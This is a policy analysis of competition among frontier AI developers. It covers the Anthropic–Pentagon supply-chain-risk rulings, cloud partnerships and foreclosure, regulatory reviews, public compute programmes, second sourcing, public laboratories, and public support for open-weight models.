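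The California court issued its full decision, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into models it had already delivered. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a prior hearing. The 2010 law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered anything less drastic. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order to contractors.

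The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's speech, and that urgency justified acting before hearing from Anthropic.

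Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Ruled unlawful in California |
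| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military suppliers and Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national-security systems | Struck down in California |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in Washington and in force |

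Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) described such petitions as unlikely to succeed but gave this one better prospects than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

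Whether the government breached its duty not to block depends partly on whose purchases it was controlling. Lin and the Pentagon agreed that the department may choose its own AI supplier. If it wants models without restrictions, it can buy them from another developer willing to sell them, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Being able to change supplier is one of the benefits of having several developers. But the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic clearly breached the duty, because it used the government's power over other companies to take away Anthropic's private customers.

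The surviving designation is harder to classify. The software a contractor uses for Pentagon work is close to a purchase by the Pentagon itself, and the majority accepted that a "clean break" would avoid a slow review of each system. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department assured the California court that the 2010 law would let contractors keep using Claude for other clients. But many companies run the same software across all their work. National Law Review expects some of them to drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid risking a violation, which would give the narrow ban some of the effect of a broad one.

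Anthropic survived all this. It had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. But a young developer that depended on a few large contractors might have lost them all before a judge could intervene.

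The ruling in Washington could also affect other suppliers. National Law Review and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that, by the same reasoning, a cloud company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, Congress could still narrow the power by requiring officials to hear from an American supplier before labelling it a risk, except in a real emergency, and to explain why they could not have bought from somebody else.

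### How a company can shut out a rival

The duty to protect entry concerns obstacles that private firms create. Suppose a startup has designed a promising model but owns no data centre. A large cloud company offers to invest $4 billion if the startup spends $3 billion of it on that company's cloud. The deal gives the startup access to chips, and the cloud company gains a customer, a share of any profits and perhaps a say in major decisions. Over the next year, the startup's engineers adapt its software to the cloud company's own chips, so switching to another provider would take months. If the contract also makes the cloud company the startup's only supplier of computing power, the cloud company can limit how large a model the startup trains.

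The cloud company also sells models. As the startup's host and part-owner, it may learn how much computing power the startup's next model needs and when it will be ready. It can also add its own assistant to office software that millions use, and sell the two only as a package, at a higher price. This is called *tying*, or making customers take one product to get another. Customers who prefer the startup's assistant then have to pay for both, and many won't. If the startup runs out of money, the cloud company can hire most of its staff and license its models without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

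Developers can do something similar to the companies that build on their models. A developer that sells a coding assistant can charge a competing one more for access to the model, give it new versions later or cut it off. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of this infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the applications of the future. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. A company has an understandable reason not to supply its main competitor, but Windsurf's customers lost a service over a deal that never closed.

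Foreclosure isn't always profitable. Suppose the startup spends $1 billion a year on the cloud, and the cloud company makes $300 million profit on that. The startup's customers pay it $2 billion a year. If the cloud company refuses to serve the startup and the startup closes, some of those customers will switch to the cloud company's own model, on which half of revenue is profit. Each 10 per cent of the startup's revenue that moves would add $100 million to the cloud company's profit, so the cloud company gains from refusing only if more than 30 per cent moves.

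A shortage of chips changes this calculation. If other customers are waiting for the same capacity, the cloud company can rent it to them and lose nothing by turning the startup away. The refusal then becomes profitable if almost any customer switches from the startup to the cloud company's own product. The danger is also greater when no other cloud has room, because the startup can't move. Competition authorities should therefore pay most attention when computing power is scarce. They should also look for milder tactics, such as giving a rival older chips or making it wait longer, which hurt the rival without the publicity of a refusal.

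### What regulators have found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The agency had required all five companies to provide information. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, rights to be consulted, exercise some control or limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could affect other firms' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else had.

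The study described possible effects of the deals without measuring actual ones, and it did not allege that anyone had broken the law. Since then, some of the terms have loosened. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and gave up that right in October. Anthropic rents computing power from both Amazon and Google. But OpenAI and Anthropic had grown valuable enough to bargain, so their experience is little evidence of how a weaker developer would fare.

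In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking a handful of large technology companies to AI developers. It then examined several as possible mergers and blocked none. The CMA lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and it did not find that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, so there was no new merger to review. In reviewing Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the CMA established that hiring a team and licensing its technology can count as a merger, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

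These reviews reveal a gap in merger law, which covers deals that give one company control of another, or at least influence over it. Much of the danger described in the FTC's study comes from contracts that restrict a developer without controlling it. In the Inflection case, the European Commission also thought a merger had taken place, but it had to drop the matter in September 2024 after the EU's highest court limited which deals national authorities may refer to the Commission.

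Authorities have moved faster against obstacles to distribution. Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to bar other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through it from January 2026, while Meta's own assistant remained in the app. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and in February 2026 the European Commission said it intended to impose a similar interim order. Interim measures suit a fast-changing market because an ordinary antitrust case takes years, and a startup may have only enough money for a few months.

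### Remedies and their cost

An authority can start by reviewing deals for their effect on a developer's independence, whatever their legal form. If a dominant company hires most of a rival's researchers and licenses the rival's models, the authority should treat this as a purchase. Buying a firm that would otherwise close raises separate questions about bailouts.

A *non-discrimination* rule would require a large cloud company to offer outside developers the same prices, chips and waiting times as its own laboratory. The rule would be hard to enforce because the laboratory pays only an internal price, which the company can set as it likes. A regulator could ask for separate accounts and a record of who received which chips and when. Applying the rule to every cloud company would discourage companies from building new data centres, since they would have to share them with competitors. The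 rule makes more sense for the few companies that customers cannot avoid.

*Interoperability* lets products from different companies work together, and *portability* lets customers take their data with them when they leave. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, starting in January 2027, forbids them from charging for it. For AI models, the equivalent might be a common format for requests, so that a hospital could replace one model with another without rewriting its software, and a right to export past conversations and the examples used for fine-tuning. The hospital would still have to test the new model, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

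There is good historical evidence that access remedies can both work and fail. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge and kept it out of other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, estimates that later innovation based on those patents rose by about 15 per cent outside telecommunications, much of it at small and medium-sized companies. The study found no increase within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out its rivals. Access to a dominant firm's technology helped entrants that had a way to reach customers. By analogy, a startup with cheap chips may still fail if its competitors control the phones and office software through which people use AI.

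Corrigan thinks the structure of the AI market is starting to become fixed and that regulators who wait may be too late. But acting early could also weaken competition, because the partnerships that worry regulators have also financed challengers. In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won its case against Google's search monopoly, asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that this would harm its ability to compete. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

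That was probably the right decision. Forcing Google to sell was meant to protect competition, but it would have weakened one of Google's competitors. That argument justifies the investment, but not every condition attached to it. A regulator could let a cloud company invest while prohibiting long exclusive contracts, limiting vetoes over deals with other clouds, and keeping the developer's technical plans from the investor's own laboratory. The investor might then offer less, say $3 billion instead of $4 billion, and the developer would have to find the rest elsewhere, which is easier for Anthropic than for an unknown startup. So the limits should be strictest for a developer with other offers, while a weaker one might need to grant a short period of exclusivity to get started.

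### What open entry cannot do

Both duties can increase the number of developers that survive, but only up to the number that fair conditions will support. The invented market has room for four developers. If unfair cloud terms raised each one's fixed cost from $5 billion a year to $7 billion, √(100/7) would be about 3.8 and there would be room for only three. A non-discrimination rule that removed the extra cost would restore room for the fourth. For a fifth to survive, the fixed cost would have to fall to $4 billion. Fair access cannot achieve that if the remaining $5 billion is what researchers, electricity and chips actually cost. If Sutton's explanation is right, even a cut in costs might not make room for another developer.

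The official dealing with the failing developer should therefore find out why it is failing before she considers a loan. If its customers left because of an unlawful government order, she can withdraw the order. If its cloud supplier charges it more than the supplier's own laboratory pays, a competition authority may be able to stop that at little public expense. But if the developer has fair access to chips and customers and still earns too little to pay for its next model, neither the duty not to block nor the duty to protect entry gives it a claim to public money.

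## Supporting developers: compute, procurement and public laboratories

When a developer cannot pay for its next model and investors will no longer fund it, only the state can keep it at the frontier. Governments already fund AI development by providing computing power, buying from developers and, in some countries, running their own laboratories. Most of this spending helps researchers and small companies, and hardly any of it is large enough to determine whether a frontier developer survives.

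### Public computing power

| Programme | Public money | Main users | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, US | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Researchers, teachers and students | Changing from a pilot into a lasting programme |
| CalCompute, California | None known by May 2026 | Undecided | Design report due on 1 January 2027 |
| AI factories, EU | Part of a supercomputing budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Researchers, startups and small firms | 19 under way |
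| AI gigafactories, EU | Up to €10 billion from the EU and member states | Public and private users in participating countries | Bidding still open |
| AI Research Resource, UK | About £300 million at first, with £1 billion more promised in 2025 | Mainly researchers | Machines running in Bristol and Cambridge |
| Sovereign AI Unit, UK | Up to £500 million | British AI companies | Funded in the 2025 spending review |

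The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The partners donate most of the computing time and access to models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years. The foundation is now paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million to run a permanent operations centre with a user portal, training and support. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (GrantExec) notes that the award does not pay for research or new computers, so the supply of computing power still depends on donors and other budgets.

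The pilot had the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a similar resource in California. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $88 million a year. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold in California's safety law, would take all of them 19 months, during which no one else could use them.

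Private donors can add to this, but not on the scale of a frontier developer. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, relaying a report by Politico, describes National Compute, a startup that pools capacity from several cloud companies. The startup planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. Anjney Midha, one of the startup's founders, said there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. At $2 an hour, the donated credits would not pay for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations.

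CalCompute exists only in law. The statute, as published on CounselStack, calls for a publicly owned cloud platform with its own staff, at the University of California if possible. A 14-person consortium must recommend how to pay for it and who may use it, but this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money. Supporters were still asking for that money in May 2026. None of the five items under the responsible agency in the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) was for CalCompute. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* puts the cost of training a leading model at $80–100 million, which a large state could afford. That figure is out of date, since even a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

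Britain has done more, though its funding has been unsteady. In August 2024 a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it promised £750 million for Edinburgh and £1 billion to expand the research resource. The Sovereign AI Unit comes closer to supporting developers, but its entire £500 million, given to one company, would cover less than two months of the $5 billion a year that each frontier developer spends in the invented market.

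British researchers also used their purchases to support competition among chipmakers. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) explains that the designers of Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer chose Intel processors because Nvidia's software would have tied them to Nvidia's hardware. It is too early to say whether that choice will work, but a public buyer may have more influence over chip suppliers than over the number of frontier developers.

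### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's 19 AI factories give startups and small firms free support, and many are attached to public supercomputers. The planned gigafactories are larger, and private consortia will build and run them. In July 2026, the EU's supercomputing body invited bids for up to seven sites (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

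Suppose a consortium builds a site for €5 billion and spends €3 billion of that on computing equipment. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the equipment's cost, or €510 million, and member states at least match it. The consortium has to raise the €5 billion itself, but it can show its lenders about €1 billion of guaranteed sales. It has to find customers for the rest of the capacity.

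These terms come from Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece. It also argues that the rules contradict the EU's aim of depending less on American cloud companies, because they let those companies be the main customers of the new sites and may exempt their services from the sovereignty conditions. The EU has so far committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, up to four smaller projects can each receive €100 million from the EU at first and €400 million later, and up to three larger ones can each receive twice as much.

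ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the deadline for AI gigafactory bids moved from 12 November to 3 December 2026 for large sites and to 4 February 2027 for medium ones, because member states wanted more time to arrange funding. Telefónica, Telia and Nokia are among the companies preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* notes that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics.

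ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an earlier informal call drew 77 proposals. Some applicants now doubt that customers will come. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing what unnamed participants told another news site, says that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people negotiating for better terms, but it matters because the consortia should have had customers waiting if several potential frontier developers in Europe lacked only chips.

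Amazon expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, which is equivalent to spending the EU's committed €1 billion roughly every two days. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the programme's whole €30 billion, most of it private, with more than $600 billion of data-centre spending by American companies in one year. Both comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the companies use most of their data centres to serve customers.

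Comparing single machines is fairer to Europe. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia processors, is one of the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). At the same 400 trillion operations a second per chip, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if it ran nothing else. A European government could therefore help to train a substantial model, and publicly funded open models already rely on such machines. But to stay at the frontier, a developer would need ever larger training runs, as well as researchers and money for failed experiments.

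If Sutton's explanation is right, even far more public computing power would not add a frontier developer. It can still be worth its price because it lets universities check companies' claims and helps train people who may later start companies. Its managers should be judged on those results and should not describe it as a way to keep several frontier developers in business.

### Paying for a second supplier

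In *second sourcing*, a buyer pays to keep a second supplier available. In the early 1980s IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed the design to AMD, which still competes with Intel. A government can do something similar by splitting a contract for AI services. A health ministry might send 80 per cent of its work to the cheapest supplier and 20 per cent to another. If the second charges 10 per cent more, the total bill rises by only 2 per cent, plus the cost of testing two systems.

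In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for prototypes of military and administrative AI agents. The contracts gave the Pentagon four suppliers to choose from but did little to keep any of the companies in business. OpenAI alone appears to spend more than $200 million a day, based on the third-quarter figures for 2026. A contract of that size matters more to a smaller developer, especially if it persuades other customers that the product is reliable.

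Having four suppliers also made it easier for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic over the limits on Claude's use. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes that developers will hold to safety limits against a government's wishes. A buyer with several suppliers can drop the one with the strictest terms, and the other suppliers will know that they could be dropped for the same reason.

### NASA's two spacecraft

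The American space agency NASA provides the best test of second sourcing. After it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. In September 2014 it awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts, worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Each company had to build a capsule, prove it safe and then fly up to six missions. NASA hoped to have both capsules certified by 2017.

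SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing, which had far more experience, did so in June 2024, but thrusters failed, helium leaked, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. Its two astronauts had expected to spend about eight days in space but had to wait nine months to return in a SpaceX capsule. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order with Boeing from six missions to four and made the next one a cargo flight.

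If NASA had chosen only the more experienced company, it would have depended on Russia for at least four more years. It could not have known this in 2014, so the case for the second contract has to rest on the odds. Suppose each supplier had a 30 per cent chance of failing and their failures were independent. A second supplier would then cut the chance of having no spacecraft from 30 per cent to 9. At SpaceX's price of $2.6 billion, the contract would be worthwhile if having no spacecraft would cost the United States more than

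$2.6 billion ÷ 0.21 ≈ $12.4 billion.

A second contract is worth less if both suppliers are likely to fail for the same reason. A buyer of AI should therefore pay extra for a second model that makes different mistakes from the first and runs on a different cloud.

NASA's desire for two suppliers also weakened its bargaining position. Its inspector general found in 2019 that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed prices, partly to keep the company as a second provider. He also estimated that a seat would cost $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX. NASA still depended on SpaceX alone. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said he would take its capsule out of service at once, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

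The precedent fits some AI contracts much better than others. NASA was the main customer for crewed flights, specified what it wanted and could easily tell whether it had been delivered. A defence ministry that needs a model for an isolated classified network is in a similar position, and its contract might lead a developer to build something it otherwise wouldn't. But most of a frontier developer's income comes from private customers, so a government contract is unlikely to pay for its next general-purpose model unless the government buys much more than it needs.

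### The price of Airbus

Airbus is the usual example of a state-supported challenger that succeeded. France and Germany set it up in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent it money to develop each new aircraft, and Airbus repaid them out of sales, so taxpayers lost some or all of the loan if an aircraft sold badly.

In *European Industrial Policy*, Damien Neven and Paul Seabright (1995) simulated the airliner market with and without Airbus. They found that Europe could expect a modest positive return, mainly because Airbus took profits from American manufacturers. That transfer was good for Europe but was not a gain to the world. Airbus also did not add a competitor permanently, because McDonnell Douglas, the weaker American manufacturer, merged with Boeing in 1997, which left two large makers of airliners. Airbus was not the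 only cause of the merger, but a government that subsidises one challenger may end up pushing out another.

Customers did receive part of the subsidies, because airlines paid less for aircraft. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik (2004) estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3 per cent after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited the subsidies, consistent with a 5 per cent rise in manufacturers' costs. Whether the lower prices before the agreement raised overall welfare depends on what the governments would otherwise have done with the money.

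Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the market entry of the Airbus A380, a very large airliner that European governments had helped to finance. They found that the A380 would take more sales from Airbus's own wide-body aircraft than from Boeing's 747. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering about 250. A government that finances a developer's next model could likewise be funding one that mainly replaces the developer's own products.

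An AI developer would have much less time than an aircraft maker to repay a loan, because customers may abandon a frontier model within months, while a successful airliner stays in production for decades. The European governments could wait for the A300 and A320 to find buyers, but backers of an AI challenger would have to finance a new generation before they knew whether the last one had paid for itself. They should also expect retaliation, since the United States and Europe fought over aircraft subsidies at the World Trade Organization for almost 17 years.

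### Public laboratories and public options

A government that wants an alternative to private developers can also provide one itself. Sitaraman and Parek examined the programmes of nine governments and found four approaches, which often exist side by side in one country:

- *Outsourced provision* means that private companies supply the resources. India's government arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten bidders, which keep ownership of them and rent them out at a discount for the first three years. This is fast, but it leaves officials with less expertise of their own and can entrench dominant suppliers.
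- In *networked collaboration*, the state funds universities and non-profits, as New York does through its Empire AI computing centre. Researchers can pursue work with no obvious profit, though they need years of reliable funding and can't provide every service the public might want.
- China and the United Arab Emirates practise *state-corporate fusion*, in which officials or ruling families direct companies through ownership and personal ties. They can move quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell public benefit from private gain.
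- A *public option* is a service that the state funds and runs beside private ones. Japan's ABCI computing system, for example, is open to companies as well as researchers. This builds public expertise and adds competition, but it takes sustained spending and skilled staff.

Sitaraman and Parek think that public options and research networks do more for competition than outsourcing does. That is plausible, but they compare the designs of programmes and do not measure their effects on the market. They concede that Japan's system is small compared with private infrastructure. None of the research networks or public options they describe keeps a developer at the frontier.

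A public option can still be valuable if it gives people an alternative to commercial providers. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) describes small-scale attempts at this by California's public colleges. The University of California, San Diego runs a service called TritonGPT, and the state's community colleges want $21 million for a shared network. They start from open-weight models, which saves them the cost of training. A director at San Diego says these models are adequate for the "vast majority of users", though the campus also offers Anthropic and OpenAI products for heavier needs. An adviser to the community colleges says users have to write better prompts to get good results. Even so, a college with its own system can keep student data in-house and negotiate harder over a commercial contract.

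A public laboratory that trained its own frontier models would cost far more. CERN, the European physics laboratory, receives well over a billion Swiss francs a year from about two dozen member states. A frontier developer in the invented market needs $5 billion, and the high estimate based on OpenAI's costs was about $42 billion. A public laboratory would also have to compete with private developers for researchers while paying public-sector salaries.

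A public laboratory that builds frontier models might be worth some of its cost if it were more careful than the companies, like the cautious public developer in the race models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But a laboratory that takes orders from ministers does little to spread political power. Most governments would do better to give a public laboratory work that companies neglect, such as safety research or models for languages with few speakers.

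### Countries with one developer or none

The United States can lose a frontier developer and still have others under its own laws. France has one well-known developer, Mistral AI, which was founded in Paris in 2023 and isn't among the three or four leaders that Goldstein and Salib count. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Most countries don't have even a developer like Mistral, so their citizens depend on foreign developers, and a foreign government may be able to cut off their access.

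A domestic developer partly protects a country against being cut off by foreign suppliers. If Washington stopped American companies from serving France, French hospitals could turn to Mistral. But Mistral trains its models on American-designed chips, so a wider export ban would eventually hurt it too. The EU has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its AI gigafactories. A country that replaced several foreign suppliers with one national champion would also depend more on a single company, and on any ministers with influence over it.

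France has a stronger reason to support Mistral as a second source. A hospital could use the best foreign model for most work and keep a Mistral model tested and ready in case the foreign service stops. The backup would not have to match frontier models, and the French state could pay for it through ordinary contracts. Those contracts should be open to other suppliers that can guarantee service if a foreign government intervenes.

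Countries could share the cost of a joint developer, as they did with Airbus. At $5 billion a year, a frontier developer would cost about $11 per resident if the EU funded it, $74 if France did and almost $2,400 if Slovenia did. At $42 billion, the figures would be about $93, $620 and $20,000. So a small country could fund a frontier developer only with partners, and even the EU would find the higher figure hard to justify. The partners would have to agree in advance who gets access when computing power is short. Otherwise Slovenia might pay its share and still be served after France and Germany.

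Securing reliable access to foreign models is cheaper than supporting a domestic developer. A government can use developers from more than one country, keep an open-weight model running on domestic machines, and require its suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model. No contract can stop a foreign government from issuing an export order, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that is already on a hospital's own computers. That model will fall behind newer ones, so the government has to replace it from time to time.

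A state without a frontier developer doesn't normally owe its citizens one. If its public services rely on foreign models, it may owe citizens uninterrupted service and a working alternative to those models, but it can usually provide both without training a frontier model. The case for a developer shared with other states is stronger where an older model would be no use, as in defending networks against attackers who have the newest models. A government would still have to show that contracts with suppliers in several countries couldn't meet the need at lower cost.

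### Matching the money to the barrier

Officials should find out what is holding an organization back before choosing how to support it. Computing grants won't help a developer that lacks customers, for example, nor will a large contract help a university that can't afford to run experiments.

| Barrier | Suitable support | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers cannot afford computing power | Public compute | They publish work, such as checks on commercial models, that they couldn't have done before |
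| A capable newcomer lacks a first large customer | A share of a public contract | It wins private customers and no longer needs a reserved share |
| A public service depends on one supplier | Second sourcing | The service switches suppliers within an agreed time |
| No company serves a need | A public option or laboratory | People use it and do better than with existing services |
| A foreign government could cut off service | A tested domestic fallback or a joint developer | Essential services keep running in a drill without the foreign models |
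| The market is too small for another frontier developer | Usually none for the developer itself | Benefits beyond lower prices exceed the full cost of repeated support |

Entry rules should describe the job and let any qualified organisation apply. When a government wants a second supplier, the rules should require that supplier to have trained its own model and to run it on a different cloud from the main supplier's. They should also limit how much a bidder must spend on its application, or only large companies will compete. If a programme is meant for newcomers, the government can exclude incumbents from part of it, but that part should shrink as the newcomers find customers.

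A support agreement should last long enough for a supplier to build something, but be short enough for officials to change their minds. Two or three years might suit a contract for AI services, with payments in stages as the supplier passes tests. A public computer needs a longer commitment because a sudden budget change can waste years of planning, as Britain's cancelled and revived projects show. The original agreement should set the end date and the conditions for renewal, before anyone has jobs or a reputation to protect.

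Someone other than the recipient and the department that chose it should judge the results. The hospital can run a simple test of its second supplier by moving a tenth of its real work there for a week, twice a year, and recording what fails. If the supplier can't cope, the hospital gives it a deadline to fix the problem. If the problem remains after that, the hospital offers the supplier's share of the contract to someone else.

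## Supporting open models

A country that can't afford to fund a frontier developer can still download an open-weight model, and so can a hospital whose AI supplier is about to close. Open models are therefore the cheapest alternative to the leading developers, as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open models now come from China. Officials have to judge whether that supply will last and what public money would add to it.

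### What a download provides

A published model's weights are close to a pure public good, since anyone can copy them. Suppose training a useful model takes 10²⁵ operations and costs about $14 million, and 1,000 hospitals, schools and small firms would each gain $20,000 from it. The total gain of $20 million makes the model worth training, but no single user would pay for it. Taxpayers can solve that problem by paying for the training once.

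Running a large model is expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A hospital would need at least 13 chips, or 16 if it rents them in the usual servers of eight. At $2 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost about $280,000 a year, no matter how many questions the doctors ask. Smaller models avoid most of this cost. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, runs on a Mac or on a PC with one consumer graphics chip, as Singh explains in *Knowledge Nugget*.

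Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call frontier models "impure public goods" because a model is useful only in combination with private goods such as chips and energy. They compare such a model to a library that lends every book freely but is so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything. The books are public goods, but only people who can pay for a guide benefit from them. They conclude that, in addition to pre-training, governments should fund hosting and *post-training*, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

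The public-good argument supports only part of that conclusion. The results of post-training are as easy to copy as the original weights, so the case for funding post-training is just as strong. But a hosted query mainly benefits the person who sends it, and that person can pay. Any company with servers can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosts can withdraw at any time. They also acknowledge that publicly funded hosting would benefit Meta and other companies that publish models.

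A government could therefore pay the full cost of producing whatever it can publish, including training, post-training, data and documentation. It could pay for hosting only for users with a separate reason to need support, such as researchers who need to look inside a large model and whose findings benefit others, or essential services that need a standby model. Everyone else can pay what their queries cost, on a commercial host or a public computer.

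### Why companies give models away

A company that publishes its weights can't charge much more for hosting the model than its rivals do, so it needs another way to profit. Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. If Nvidia spends $100 million on a model and keeps half of every extra dollar of chip sales, the model pays for itself once it leads customers to buy another $200 million of chips. Amazon recently published its first open-weight model, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, a UA.News article relaying a CNBC report. An analyst it quotes thinks open models may bring business to a company's cloud and hardware, but is unsure whether the revenue will last.

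These motives help explain why 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July 2026. More than 270 had signed it by 3 August. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that the letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing power, fund datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development. Truthout objects that this would use public resources to build markets for private products. The objection is fair when applied to subsidies for releases that a chipmaker would have paid for anyway, but weaker when applied to the request to avoid restrictions. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* presents new policies that impede open-weight developers as the greatest threat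 to the American lead, which is an argument for the duty not to block.

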